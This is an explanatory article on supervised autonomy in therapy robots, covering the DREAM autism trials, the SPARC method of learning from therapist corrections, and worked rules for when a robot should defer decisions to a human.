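A rough calculation shows what passive acceptance demands of the supervisor. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the robot proposes 200 actions in a session and that 5 percent of them, or ten, are unsuitable. The therapist misses one unsuitable proposal in five. Every missed proposal goes ahead, so the number that reach the child is

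200 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 2.

If a session includes ten unsuitable proposals and the therapist catches 80 percent of them, an average of two per session will get through. If each miss is independent of the others, the chance of catching all ten is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent, so roughly nine sessions in ten would include at least one unsuitable action. For an even chance of catching all ten, the therapist could miss only about one in fifteen.

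The result depends on the therapist's attention as much as on the software, as some variations on the example show.

| Illustrative session of 200 proposals | Unsuitable proposals | Missed by the therapist | Unsuitable actions that reach the child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 10 | 1 in 5 | 2 |
| Better software, same attention | 4 | 1 in 5 | Fewer than 1 on average |
| Better software, less attention | 4 | 1 in 2 | 2 |
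| Half of the unsuitable proposals come while the child is upset | 10 | 3 of those 5, and 1 of the other 5 | 4 |

With the better software, 49 proposals out of 50 are fine, so a therapist might naturally stop reading them closely. This automation bias could cancel out the improvement in the robot. The last row seems more worrying, because misses are no longer assumed to be independent. A script is most likely to be wrong when a child becomes distressed, which is also when a therapist who supervises alone will be looking at the child. The average also doesn't measure harm, since slightly late praise and a loud noise that frightens a child who hates loud noises each count as one unsuitable action.

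DREAM was more optimistic, arguing in a 2019 document that a process of suggestion and correction "ensures that the right action is always executed". That follows only if the supervisor never misses anything and always knows better. Later in the document, the project lists this assumption of a perfect supervisor among the limits of its learning method, which uses the same process.

Requiring explicit approval would stop unread proposals from going ahead. But the median session in the clinic trial lasted 32 minutes, so 200 approvals would mean a tap about every ten seconds, and a therapist who taps that often may well stop reading the proposals. A mixed rule looks better. Routine praise could go ahead unless the therapist objects, while the few actions that might upset the particular child would need explicit approval.

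### The first phase, with an operator in control

DREAM began with a remotely controlled robot, whose operators imitated how supervised autonomy was later supposed to work. This let the project test the therapy before the software was ready. Eleven autistic children aged three to five each had six to eight baseline sessions, followed by eight sessions with the robot and eight with a human partner, in random order.

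The results differed by task. In turn-taking, the robot did as well as or better than the human partner, especially with children who started with weaker skills. In joint attention, most children performed about equally well with both. In imitation, Esteban and colleagues found that the robot seemed less effective, but most children could already imitate well at baseline, so they had little room to improve.

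The children nevertheless looked at the robot more than at the human partner during imitation, and showed more positive emotion with it. In the project's first results, therefore, greater interest in the robot did not come with greater progress on the task. Children also showed more of both helpful and unhelpful behaviour when the robot was present, so more activity did not necessarily make a session better.

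Each child worked with both partners, so the comparison didn't depend on having two well-matched groups, but learning carries over from one partner to the other. A child who learns to wait for a human on Monday may wait for the robot on Wednesday, and the robot then appears to deserve some of the credit. The obvious next step was a larger trial with separate groups.

### Two randomised trials

*Efficacy and effectiveness of robot-assisted therapy for autism spectrum disorder* (David, Baxter and colleagues, *Science Robotics*, 2025) reports two such trials. The first, in clinics, enrolled 69 children with a mean age of 4.4 years. The second enrolled 63 children with a mean age of 5.9 and used a simpler set-up suitable for schools or homes. In both, outcomes with the robot were equivalent to those of standard treatment. Children in the clinic trial were also significantly more engaged with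 the robot, which The Star's *Robots are teaching autistic children social skills and it's actually working* (2026) describes as more smiling and eye contact.

The clinic trial tested supervised autonomy at three sites in Romania between March 2017 and August 2018. Children in the comparison group followed the same scripts with a human partner, who worked from memory or paper instead of software. The therapists measured progress with the Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule, a structured observation that clinicians use to diagnose autism, and with tests of the three skills. Billing and colleagues kept the robot from learning during the trial and held its responses constant so that every child received the same treatment.

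The registration, as reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The Efficacy of Robot-enhanced Therapy for Children With Autism Spectrum Disorders (DREAM-RCT)*, describes an equivalence design, which tests whether the difference between two treatments is small enough to ignore, by a standard the researchers choose in advance. Showing equivalence is stronger than failing to find a difference, which can happen just because a trial is small.

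The published session counts differ. David and colleagues report 12 biweekly sessions, and Byford, in *Robot-assisted therapy may help kids with autism*, specifies that this means twice a week. The registration lists eight sessions of about 45 minutes. Billing and colleagues also count eight treatment sessions, with an assessment before and another after. Each assessment combined the diagnostic observation with a separate test of the three skills. If each of these took its own session, the assessments would account for the other four sessions, and the children would have had eight sessions of treatment rather than 12. No published explanation confirms this, but it fits the numbers.

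Of the 70 children whom the researchers randomised, nine didn't continue after the first assessment, in some cases because their skills were already too good. Of the other 61, 30 worked with the robot and 31 with a human. Only 41 completed all eight sessions and the final assessment. The remaining 20 completed four or five sessions on average. Dropout is a particular concern in an equivalence trial because two treatments that children barely receive will tend to look alike, even if one would have worked better had the children completed it.

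The second trial probably tested a different division of control. *DREAM Lite* (Mazel and Matu, 2021) describes a simplified version of the system that was being tested in ten educational institutions in Cluj-Napoca in 2019. The researchers removed the external cameras and depth sensors, which would have been impractical in a school, and accepted that this greatly reduced the robot's ability to make decisions. One therapist controlled the robot from a tablet while working with the child. At that point the study had 68 children, each with five sessions: an assessment, three treatment sessions of about 30 minutes, and a final assessment. The researchers, city and session count all match the second trial in *Science Robotics*, so the two are very likely the same study.

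If so, the comparison group complicates the result. Mazel and Matu planned to compare the robot with a waiting-list group, whose members would continue their usual special education for two weeks. David and colleagues describe the outcomes as equivalent to standard treatment. If "standard treatment" means that special education, then three sessions with the robot added nothing measurable to it, which is much less impressive than matching a therapist. The researchers may have changed the comparison after 2019, in which case this concern would not apply.

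The two set-ups also suggest a trade-off: the more autonomous robot needed more staff. DREAM had set out to reduce therapists' workload by making the robot more autonomous, and HealthDay's *robot assisted therapy beneficial for children with autism* (2026) quotes the researchers' hope of "reducing the human workload that traditional therapies impose". In the clinic trial, however, sessions took two adults with or without the robot. Sessions with the robot needed a therapist at the table and a supervisor behind the child, while sessions without it needed a therapist at the table and a human partner. The simplified version could run with one adult, but only by handing most of the robot's decisions back to that person.

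### What equivalence can and cannot show

In the clinic trial, young autistic children who practised these skills with a supervised robot did about as well as those who practised with a person, and they seemed to enjoy it more. A clinic that already has the equipment and staff therefore has some reason to think that using the robot won't slow children's progress.

It is less certain that either treatment caused the improvement. According to The Star, the researchers cautioned that neither trial had a group of children who received no therapy. Children between three and six develop quickly, and many get other help at the same time. If both groups improved mainly because they grew older, the two treatments would still appear equivalent.

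Higher engagement, such as smiling more at a NAO, may help a child stay in therapy, but it is weak evidence of learning that lasts outside it, for example in play with a classmate. In *Engagement Is Not Transfer*, Meng, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied autistic children who used a consumer robot at home and then had it taken away, and concluded that high engagement did not guarantee that social skills would transfer to other people. The study didn't use DREAM's NAO robot, therapists or scripts, so its finding doesn't refute the clinic trial.

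A Dutch trial used a better design for isolating what a robot contributes. It tested pivotal response treatment, which builds social communication through play that the child finds motivating. According to a summary in Physician's Weekly, 73 children aged three to eight received the treatment alone (25), the treatment with a robot (25) or their usual care (23). Directly after treatment, the groups did not differ significantly in social communication as rated by parents and teachers, or in overall functioning as rated by assessors who didn't know which group a child was in. Three months later, the robot group showed the largest gains. Because the groups were small and did not differ at the end of treatment, this result justifies a bigger trial but does not establish a benefit. The trial is more informative than DREAM's in one respect, because its usual-care group shows that neither version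 of the treatment clearly beat what the children would have received anyway over those 20 weeks.

None of these trials compared different ways of dividing control. DREAM's clinic trial compared a supervised robot with a human partner. The Dutch groups differed in whether the children got the treatment and whether a robot took part. Comparing DREAM's own studies with each other doesn't help much either, because the remotely controlled robot, the supervised robot and the tablet version were used with different children, for different numbers of sessions and partly in different places, any of which could explain a difference in results.

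Equivalence to standard therapy therefore doesn't show that a veto over each action is the best arrangement. Children might have done just as well if the robot had run the script without a veto, with a therapist nearby to stop it, or better if the therapist had chosen every response by hand.

The number of overrides would help show how much the results depended on the supervisors, but the abstract of the trials doesn't give it. Billing and colleagues' public dataset doesn't include it either, since it contains the children's movements, gaze and diagnostic scores but not the robot's proposals or the therapists' corrections. If the supervisors replaced one proposal in three, the results were largely due to their decisions, whereas a rate of one in 200 would mean that the robot was close to running the sessions alone. In that case, either the software was very good or the supervisors had stopped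 checking. To find out which, someone would have to review the sessions and judge each action without knowing whether the supervisor had intervened. The project recorded every session on video, so a study could start from those recordings if the children's families agreed.

A direct test would keep the robot, scripts and therapists the same and randomise only the rule for therapist control: explicit approval, passive acceptance, or a stop button alone. It would count the unsuitable actions that reached each child and measure the child's progress and the therapist's effort. It would need far more children than DREAM had, because the differences in effect between the three rules would probably be much smaller than the difference between therapy and no therapy.

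## Progressive autonomy, in which the robot learns from the therapist's corrections

DREAM's clinic robot did not learn when the therapist overrode it. If it misjudged a half-finished reach for the drum on Monday, it would misjudge the same movement on Wednesday, and the therapist would have to step in again. The project's separate learning method aimed at progressive autonomy, in which the robot learns from the supervisor's selections and corrections and gradually takes over choices, leaving the supervisor less to do. Experiments since 2015 give fair evidence that a robot can learn this way, but much weaker evidence that the supervisor's work shrinks.

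### Why trial and error is unsuitable with patients

Software that learns from experience usually does so by reinforcement learning. The program tries an action, receives a number called a reward, and comes to favour the actions that earned the most. It can only find out what a new action earns by trying it, which engineers call exploration. A chess program can lose a million games this way without harming anyone, but a robot coach learning how many lifts are too many for a stroke patient would have to ask him for too many. It would probably have to do so more than once, because he might have been tired the first time for some other reason.

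For this reason, Senft, Baxter and colleagues, in *SPARC* (2015), ruled out random exploration with autistic children. Exercise patients are at risk partly because they comply with the robot's guidance. Ross, Broz and Baillie (2019), in *Towards an Adaptive Robot for Sports and Rehabilitation Coaching*, cite an experiment in which only 10 percent of participants had inwardly questioned a robot therapist's guidance. They warn that blindly following a robot that is still exploring could be dangerous.

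Reinforcement learning also needs more practice than any one patient could provide. Bettosi, Baillie and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning for Social Robot-Led Physiotherapy*, trained an exercise coach over 5,555 simulated sessions. At three sessions a week, a patient would need more than 35 years to complete that many.

### The SPARC method, step by step

The alternative that came out of DREAM is SPARC, short for Supervised Progressively Autonomous Robot Competencies. Emmanuel Senft and colleagues at Plymouth University designed it so that the robot could learn from its mistakes without having to carry them out. It repeats one loop throughout a session:

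1. Observe the state *s*, a list of numbers describing the patient and the activity.
2. Propose the action *a* that the current policy rates highest in *s*, and show it to the supervisor.
3. Wait a short time, typically two or three seconds.
4. If the supervisor has chosen another action *a′*, carry out *a′*. Otherwise carry out *a*.
5. Store the state together with the action carried out, and a mark for how the supervisor responded.
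6. Update the policy from all the stored cases and return to step 1.

At the start the robot has no stored cases, so the supervisor chooses every action, as in Wizard of Oz control. The robot's proposals become more useful as cases accumulate. Predictive text on a phone works in much the same way, but without passive acceptance, in which a proposal goes ahead unless the supervisor objects.

Step 6 can work in different ways. The Plymouth group used a small neural network in its first experiment, a table of action values in its second and a nearest-neighbour rule in its third. With the nearest-neighbour rule, the robot finds the stored situation most like the present one and proposes what worked then.

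### How one correction changes the next proposal

Suppose the stroke patient does his first sessions in a clinic, where his physiotherapist can watch the robot's proposals on a screen. The software describes each moment by three numbers between 0 and 1: the speed of the last lift compared with his best, how far he leaned back, and how much of the set he has finished. The similarity between two moments is

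similarity = 1 − (sum of the squared differences) / 3.

For each possible action, the robot finds the most similar stored case and multiplies that case's similarity by its mark, which is 1 for an action that the physiotherapist chose or approved. It proposes the action with the highest result. The numbers here are invented, but the rule closely follows one from a study of a running coach described below.

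| Stored case | Speed | Lean | Set finished | Action | Similarity on Monday | Similarity on Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | "Two more" | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | "Take a rest" | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| C, added on Monday | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.8 | Ask about pain | – | 0.99 |

On Monday, after the eighth lift, the readings are 0.7, 0.3 and 0.8. Case A is closer than case B, so the robot proposes "two more". The physiotherapist has seen the man wince and replaces this with a question about pain. The software stores the readings and the question as case C. On Wednesday the readings are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.7, which are closest to case C, so the robot proposes asking about pain, where it would otherwise have proposed "two more" again.

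The method is attractive because the robot needed only one correction. But the physiotherapist was reacting to a wince, and none of the three numbers measures wincing. The robot will now ask about pain whenever the man is a little slow near the end of a set, whether or not he has winced, and it will still miss a wince on his first lift. In their third experiment, Senft and colleagues let the supervisor tap the features that had mattered for a choice, so that the software would ignore the rest. This helps only if the sensors measure the important feature.

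### The Plymouth experiments

In the first test, ten members of a robotics research group supervised a NAO robot that was helping a second NAO, standing in for a child, to sort pictures of happy and sad faces. The second NAO ran a simple model of engagement and motivation, so every supervisor worked with the same simulated child. The supervised robot could prompt, praise, give supportive feedback after an error, or wait. It proposed one of these actions and carried it out after three seconds unless the supervisor picked another. Each person spent ten minutes with a robot that learned from the supervisor's choices and ten with one that proposed actions at random.

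Senft and colleagues found that the child robot performed about equally well whether the supervised robot learned from corrections or proposed actions at random. Supervisors who started with the learning robot replaced 31 percent of its actions and then 68 percent of the random robot's. Those who started with the random robot replaced 50 percent of its actions and then 46 percent of the learning robot's, a difference that could easily be chance. Supervisors tended to find the learning robot less work, most clearly when they had struggled with the random one first. Random proposals are a weak baseline, though, and Senft and colleagues acknowledge that SPARC reduces how often supervisors must act but not how closely they must watch.

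A second experiment compared SPARC with another way of learning from people. *Supervised Autonomy for Online Learning in Human-Robot Interaction* (Senft, Baxter and colleagues, 2017) asked 40 people, few of whom knew much about machine learning, to teach a simulated robot to bake a cake, in three sessions with each method. In the other method, the teacher could point out objects to use, but the robot acted first and the teacher then rewarded or punished the result.

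SPARC did better on almost every measure. In the first session, the median teaching time was about 9 minutes with SPARC and 16 with rewards. Participants reported a lower workload with SPARC, and 38 of the 40 preferred it. For work with patients, the most important result is the number of failures, such as putting the spoon in the oven. By their last session with SPARC, more than half of the participants had taught the robot the whole task without any failures. An expert using rewards as well as possible still averaged about three failures each time, because a reward arrives only after the mistake.

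The size of the advantage is less certain. Only one in eight participants succeeded with rewards, whereas 12 of 13 did in the original study of that method. Senft and colleagues attribute this to the earlier participants' greater knowledge of machine learning. SPARC users could also command every action, while the rival method let them steer only some, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of correcting a robot in advance from that of having more control. The task was also set in a simulated kitchen, where users could take their time, whereas a child in therapy may get bored waiting.

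In the third experiment, reported in *Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance* (2019), Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues tested the method with 75 children aged eight to ten in two Plymouth primary schools. Each child played a touchscreen game about food chains, keeping ten animals alive by working out what they eat, while a NAO robot sat opposite. For 25 children, the robot gave instructions and then no help. For another 25, a psychology PhD student who did not know the study's hypotheses taught the robot through SPARC. For the last 25, the robot acted on its own, using what it had learned. The robot had 655 possible actions, from congratulating the child to moving a mouse closer to some wheat, and its input was 210 numbers describing the situation.

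After little more than three hours of teaching, the unsupervised robot used only kinds of action its teacher had used, and timed them much as she had, though it used some more or less often. Children with either active robot found more correct pairs of animal and food than children with the passive one, but test scores showed that all three groups learned about the same amount. Senft and colleagues acknowledge that a policy written by hand, or even a random one, might have done as well as the learned one.

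The teacher did not hand over more of the choices to the robot as the study went on. The numbers of actions she accepted, rejected and initiated stayed about the same from the first child to the twenty-fifth. She wrote in her diary that the work was getting easier, and she began typing notes during sessions. But the robot proposed actions so often that she sometimes had no time to judge them, and late in the study she was still cancelling suggestions she considered valid.

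### A fitness instructor trains a running coach

The nearest test in physical exercise involved healthy adults on a treadmill. Winkle, Lemaignan and colleagues (2020), in *In-Situ Learning from a Domain Expert for Real World Socially Assistive Robot*, applied the method to Couch to 5k, a nine-week programme from Britain's National Health Service that builds from short runs to 30 minutes of continuous running. A Pepper robot stood by the treadmill in a university gym. It announced when to run and walk, and chose when to praise, joke, sympathise, or tell the runner to speed up or slow down. A fitness instructor helped design these actions over six meetings and then supervised the robot from a tablet.

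Ten people aged 26 to 60 took part, and one dropped out. At first they alternated between the learning robot and a second version that followed rules written with the same instructor. They then trained with only the learning robot for nine to 13 sessions before it ran without the instructor. The paper reports 28 autonomous sessions with nine participants. Katie Winkle's doctoral thesis, *Expert-informed design and automation of persuasive, socially assistive robots* (2021), reports 32, after 151 training sessions.

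When it acted without supervision, the robot chose its actions in proportions close to those it had used under supervision. The instructor had singled out two runners as needing different kinds of support, and the robot's mix of actions differed significantly between them, while the rule-based version treated them almost identically. This partly addresses the problem of therapists who have "a feel" for a patient but can't put it into words, because the robot could copy the instructor's approach to each runner from his choices without him having to explain it.

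Winkle and colleagues concluded that the robot had learned what to do and for whom, but not when. Its software reassessed the situation twice a second, generated a suggestion every time, and never learned that doing nothing may be the right choice. The researchers limited the robot to one suggestion every 30 seconds, as in the rule-based version, so a fixed rule restricted the learned policy in the autonomous sessions. The fault would matter more in therapy than on a treadmill, because the five-year-old at the drum needs a partner who gives her time to stop herself. A therapist who waits quietly during those seconds gives the robot no example to learn from unless the software records waiting as an action.

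The instructor left "speed up" out of the rule-based version because he could not specify when it would be safe. The learned version kept it, so the robot could give that instruction when he wasn't supervising, with only his past examples to go on. With a stroke patient, the therapist should probably keep control of any action that no therapist is willing to write a rule for.

### Successors in physiotherapy and elsewhere

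Later projects differ over how a robot should acquire the expert's knowledge. *LEADOR* (2021) keeps live teaching and makes it part of the design process. It argues that people who automate a robot themselves, in the place where it will work, gain a sound understanding of what it can do. *Introducing CARESSER* (Andriella, Torras and colleagues, 2022) combines therapists' stated knowledge with their demonstrations to teach a robot how to assist in cognitive therapy.

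Bettosi and colleagues returned to reinforcement learning but trained their program in simulation, so that it made its mistakes there rather than with patients. They asked 33 people, nearly all of them physiotherapists or occupational therapists, to play patients of varying ability while a researcher operated a humanoid robot that led them through three arm exercises. The team used the 63 recorded sessions to develop a model of how patients tire. The program then trained on this model to learn how many repetitions to request in each of a session's 18 sets. Its reward weighted repetitions achieved at 0.8 and keeping the patient's reported exertion moderate at 0.2.

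In simulation, the program adapted within about three sets when a patient was having a bad day. Until then it set the target too high, and Bettosi and colleagues report that it often overexerts patients who arrive tired. It was also slow to raise the target for weaker patients who were having a good day. The researchers have not yet tested the program on patients.

The clinicians in that project influenced the policy only by acting out patients, and no therapist corrects the robot during a session. How hard the robot pushes someone depends largely on the two weights, which a physiotherapist might never see. SPARC gives a therapist a say in every action, but the therapist must sit through the training. It would be sensible to have the robot practise in simulation first and then let a physiotherapist correct what it has learned during supervised sessions, though none of these projects has tested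 that.

### What the supervisor's silence teaches

If the physiotherapist had been adjusting the man's chair during Monday's eighth lift and had not seen the screen, the robot would have said "two more", and the software would have stored this as a good choice for a man who had just winced. On Wednesday, "two more" would have scored 0.99, and the robot would have proposed it with more support than before. The same would have happened if the physiotherapist had agreed with the proposal, or had disagreed but responded too slowly. Senft and colleagues name this as a limitation of their method, because it reinforces actions that the teacher lets through by inattention and must correct later.

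Their first experiment suggests how often this might happen. The random robot chose among four actions, so if only one had been right at each moment, its supervisors would have replaced about 75 percent of its proposals. They replaced between 50 and 68 percent. Several actions may sometimes have been acceptable, so inattention may not explain the whole gap. Software that treated silence as approval would have recorded between a third and a half of the random actions as good examples.

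How misleading silence is depends on the moment. Let *u* be the share of proposals that are unsuitable and *m* the share of those that the supervisor misses. If the supervisor never overrides a suitable proposal, the chance that a silently accepted action was unsuitable is

*um* / (*um* + 1 − *u*).

In the previous section's invented example, 5 percent of the robot's proposals are unsuitable and the therapist misses one in five of those. About 1 percent of the proposals left uncorrected are then unsuitable, and a robot can learn well from data that clean. If half the proposals were unsuitable when the child is upset, and the therapist missed 60 percent of those while comforting her, the share would rise to 37.5 percent. A robot that treats silence as approval can therefore learn routine praise well, but it will learn poorly what to do in a crisis.

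A trainer's silence can also mean different things. According to *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, some trainers stay silent when the learner is right and others when it is wrong. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, developed software that models a trainer's strategy instead of assuming that everyone uses the same one. The same behaviour can also get different feedback over time. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) reports that people training a virtual dog gave middling behaviour slightly positive feedback if the dog had been bad before, and negative feedback if it had been middling or good. A therapist who lets a clumsy prompt pass in the first week, because the robot has been worse, may override the same prompt in the fifth. Trainers also give less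 feedback as training goes on, perhaps because the learner has improved or because they are tired.

The obvious fix is to record approval and non-response separately. In the cake-baking experiment, an uncorrected action earned 0.25 and a correction 0.5, so silence still counted in the action's favour, though by less. Winkle and colleagues went further with their running coach, scoring an action 1 if the instructor chose or actively accepted it, −1 if he refused it, and 0 if he let it pass.

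Under the nearest-neighbour rule, recording a zero when the therapist doesn't answer can count against the action. In the example, Monday's unanswered "two more" would be the closest case for that action on Wednesday, giving it a score of 0.99 × 0 = 0. The software would therefore ignore case A, where the physiotherapist had approved "two more" in a fairly similar situation, and the robot would propose a rest instead. To make silence neutral, the software would have to skip unanswered cases when it searches the store.

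If the robot skips unanswered proposals, it may lose most of the data from a session. When a therapist responds to ten proposals out of 200, the robot has only ten cases to learn from, mostly its own errors. The therapist could explicitly approve more proposals, but that brings back the tapping that passive acceptance was meant to avoid. Reviewing perhaps a dozen unanswered proposals on video after the session would take less effort. It would also let the clinic estimate *m*, which it can't do from the therapist's silence alone.

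The timing of a supervisor's intervention may also be informative. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) treats it as a sign of how much error the person will tolerate. An instant override could mean that a proposal was plainly wrong, but a late one is harder to interpret in therapy, because the therapist may have had doubts or may have been watching the child until then.

Corrections are not entirely reliable either. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people experienced in operating robots remotely supervised a simulated one as it learned three tasks. When they corrected the robot, their action was better than its own only 52 to 70 percent of the time, depending on the person, and the paper recommends treating corrections as soft guidance. Therapists may do better with patients they know, but corrections can also mislead in another way. In the third session, the classroom teacher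 wrote in her diary that she was "skipping/cancelling all in order to avoid inappropriate suggestions". The software gave each refused suggestion a negative mark, including the good ones. The same problem arises with self-driving cars. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) describes methods that count every stretch without an intervention as good enough, and notes that they work well only if the expert intervenes consistently.

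### One therapist's habits and the events that never came up

A robot that learns from one person copies that person's habits along with their skill. The classroom teacher never used one of the seven kinds of action available to her, so the robot never used it either. The data could not show whether she had rejected it for a good reason or simply preferred another button. In the kitchen simulation, 79 successful lessons produced 47 different ways of baking the same cake. Therapists probably vary at least as much. A robot taught by a physiotherapist who always asks for two more lifts would do the same, including with patients the physiotherapist has never met.

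Training by several therapists would dilute individual habits, but pooling their cases could make the robot erratic. If one therapist prompts a hesitating child at once and another waits ten seconds, a nearest-neighbour rule copies whichever therapist's case is more similar to the current moment. It would be better to keep their cases separate, or to have the therapists settle the disagreement before training starts. Habits are easier to trace with a nearest-neighbour rule than with a neural network, because the software can show the stored case behind any proposal and a therapist can delete it.

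A robot may also finish training without encountering a rare event. Suppose a child has a panic attack in one session out of 40. The chance that 25 training sessions, the number the classroom robot had, include none is (39/40)^25, or about 53 percent. The robot would then have no example of the event a therapist most wants it prepared for. A nearest-neighbour rule would still select the closest case, which for a child covering her ears may be one in which she was bored. Requiring a minimum similarity can stop the robot from proposing an action based on that case, but only if its sensors register that something is unusual. For foreseeable emergencies, it is safer for the therapist to write the response in advance than to wait for the robot to learn it from a session.

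### When authority should pass to the learned policy

Learning extends the robot's abilities but not its authority. Under passive acceptance, however, a therapist who objects less and less often may hand over the session without ever deciding to. In the classroom study, the researchers made the handover explicit by replacing the teacher's tablet, after the twenty-fifth child, with a program that accepted every proposal after a short delay. With the running coach, it was up to the expert to switch to autonomous mode once the robot's suggestions seemed good enough.

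The number of overrides is a poor measure of whether the robot has learned. The classroom teacher's overrides never fell, yet her robot went on to work acceptably alone. Elsewhere, overrides might fall because of automation bias even if the robot has learned nothing. A fairer test is to hide the robot's proposals from the therapist, who runs the session by hand while the software records what it would have done. A second therapist then judges the disagreements without knowing which choices were the software's.

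The number of checks needed depends on the acceptable risk. If the robot makes *n* independent choices and none is unsuitable, we can be 95 percent confident that its true error rate is below roughly 3/*n*. Showing that fewer than one choice in 100 is unsuitable takes about 300 suitable choices in a row. A robot that praises a child 50 times a session could reach that in six sessions. A decision that comes up once a session, such as whether to carry on after a complaint of pain, would take 300 sessions, which is longer than most courses of therapy. The therapist should therefore hand over authority for one kind of decision at a time, with routine praise among the first. For some decisions, a single patient may never provide enough evidence to justify the handover.

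The therapist also has to be able to take authority back. As the man's arm gets stronger, the cases stored in his second week, when he needed a rest after six lifts, no longer describe him. The girl learns to wait, and prompts that once helped begin to interrupt her. If the robot keeps learning after the handover with nobody correcting it, it will treat every unopposed action as confirmation of its old policy, but if it stops learning, the policy will slowly go out of date. Either way, the therapist has to return at intervals, supervise a session and renew or withdraw the robot's permission.

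## Deferral and when the robot should hand a decision back

Deferral is when the robot hands a decision to a human instead of acting on its own choice. A robot that is allowed to make one kind of decision does not have to make every decision of that kind. For example, it may usually choose how many lifts a stroke patient does, but do better to ask someone when his movements look unlike anything in its records.

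### How deferral differs from an override, a refusal and a stop

A supervisor overrides the robot after seeing that it is about to do something unsuitable, whereas the robot itself starts a deferral. Deferral can therefore work when the supervisor isn't watching, provided that the software detects a reason to ask. When the robot refuses to do something, such as lead a tenth lift when the plan allows nine, nobody has to decide anything further. An emergency stop ends the activity before anyone decides what to do next. One incident can involve several of these. If the man cries out, the robot stops, then defers to his physiotherapist on whether he may repeat the cup lift.

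A robot that has deferred shouldn't act if nobody answers, because it has no action waiting to go ahead. This differs from passive acceptance, where a proposal goes ahead if the therapist doesn't respond. If a designer lets the robot choose the option it ranks highest after 20 seconds of silence, the robot is making a proposal again, not deferring.

The power to override isn't enough, because people often fail to use it. *Evaluation of a semi-autonomous attentive listening system with takeover prompting* (Kawai, Lala and colleagues, 2024) describes an on-screen character that listens while people talk about topics such as a recent holiday. A remote operator could take over its voice. In pilot tests, the researchers told operators to step in whenever the conversation seemed to be breaking down. Nearly half never did, even during long silences, and users rated the system no better than a fully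 automatic one. The researchers suspected that operators held back because they were new to the task, felt it was rude to interrupt, or couldn't tell when to help.

A later version of the software prompted the operator under simple conditions, such as four seconds of silence from the user or three stock replies in a row from the character. Twenty students rated this version more empathetic and interested than another 20 rated the automatic one, but not significantly more natural, better timed or more satisfying. The students knew an operator might join in and could hear the voice change, which may have influenced their ratings. The pilot tests are more relevant to therapy because they suggest that a supervisor may need the robot to signal when to intervene.

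### A rule for when to ask

Suppose the robot's preferred action is right with probability *p*. A wrong action costs *W*, and interrupting the therapist costs *I*, measured in the same units. The therapist gets this kind of decision wrong with probability *e*. If the robot acts, the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*W*. If it asks, the cost is *I*, plus *eW* because the therapist may also choose wrongly. The robot should therefore act when

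(1 − *p*)*W* < *I* + *eW*,

which rearranges to

*p* > 1 − *e* − *I*/*W*.

The figures below are illustrative. They are based on a penalty of 1 for an interruption and an assumed therapist error rate of 5 percent.

| Decision | Cost of a wrong action (*W*) | The robot acts if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Praise the child's turn | 2 | 0.45 |
| Move to a harder exercise | 10 | 0.85 |
| Continue after signs of pain | 100 | 0.94 |

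In the first row, the robot would praise the child even when it was slightly more likely to be wrong than right, because a mistaken "well done" does little harm and a question about every turn would spoil the game. The robot needs to be fairly sure before it sets a harder exercise, because the patient may fail and become discouraged. After signs of pain, it should nearly always ask.

However large *W* becomes, the threshold never rises above 1 − *e*, which is 0.95 here, so the robot needn't be more reliable than the person it would otherwise ask. This limit also means that nobody has to estimate the harm of an injury exactly. Raising *W* for continuing through pain from 50 to 200 only moves the threshold from 0.93 to 0.945. The estimate matters more for minor mistakes. Raising *W* for mistaken praise from 2 to 4 moves the threshold from 0.45 to 0.70.

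The therapist's error rate matters at every level, and 5 percent may be too low. *Designing Personalized Interaction of a Socially Assistive Robot for Stroke Rehabilitation Therapy* (2020) tested software that rates three arm movements: bringing a cup to the mouth, switching on a light and moving a cane forward. The software matched a therapist's ratings with average F1 scores of 0.80 to 0.83, comparable with the agreement between two therapists. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls both when software misses cases and when it raises false ones.) An F1 score isn't an error rate, and when two therapists disagree, both ratings may be reasonable. Still, the result suggests that *e* could be closer to 0.2 for judging movements. The threshold for a harder exercise would then drop from 0.85 to 0.70, because the therapist's answer would be less reliable.

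The rule also treats each question in isolation. If the robot makes 200 choices in half an hour and falls short of the threshold on one in five, it will interrupt the therapist every 45 seconds. A therapist interrupted that often will probably start answering without looking, so *I* and *e* both rise with the number of questions.

### When the supervisor is hard to reach

During a session at home, the physiotherapist may be across town with another patient. Suppose that the penalty for reaching her is 50 instead of 1. The threshold for continuing after signs of pain then falls to 1 − 0.05 − 0.5 = 0.45, the same as for praise. The robot would continue despite the man's signs of pain, on worse than even odds, only because his physiotherapist was hard to reach.

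This happens because the rule offers only two options, and a third one repairs it. The robot can stop the exercise, or keep up a holding behaviour, meaning a safe, neutral activity while it waits for a human decision. If that costs *H*, the robot should pick whichever is smallest of

(1 − *p*)*W*, *I* + *eW*, and *H*.

Suppose losing the rest of the exercise carries a penalty of 10. When the physiotherapist is in the room, asking her carries a penalty of 1 + 5 = 6, so the robot asks unless *p* is above 0.94. When she is across town, asking carries a penalty of 55 and stopping carries a penalty of 10, so the robot stops unless *p* is above 0.90. Her absence now barely changes how sure the robot must be before it carries on.

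The longer the robot holds, the more it disrupts the therapy, and this happens faster with some patients than others. The man can rest his arm on the table for five minutes without harm. The five-year-old at the drum may put up with ten seconds of the robot looking around and swaying, but after a minute she will have left the table. A holding behaviour therefore needs a time limit and a safe way to end the activity when time runs out.

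The robot's behavior while it defers also has to seem neutral to the patient. If it keeps smiling after a doubtful attempt, the patient may take the smile as praise, and the robot will have made the judgment it meant to leave to the therapist. Stopping abruptly can also be unsafe. For example, a man holding a cup at shoulder height needs to be told to lower it.

### Confidence, and what DREAM's robot could recognise

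The rule depends on *p*, which the robot has to estimate itself. Its estimates are calibrated if about 95 in 100 of the choices it rates at 95 percent are right. If only 70 are right, continuing after signs of pain has an expected loss of 30, compared with 6 for asking. The overconfident robot still continues without asking, because its estimate is above the threshold.

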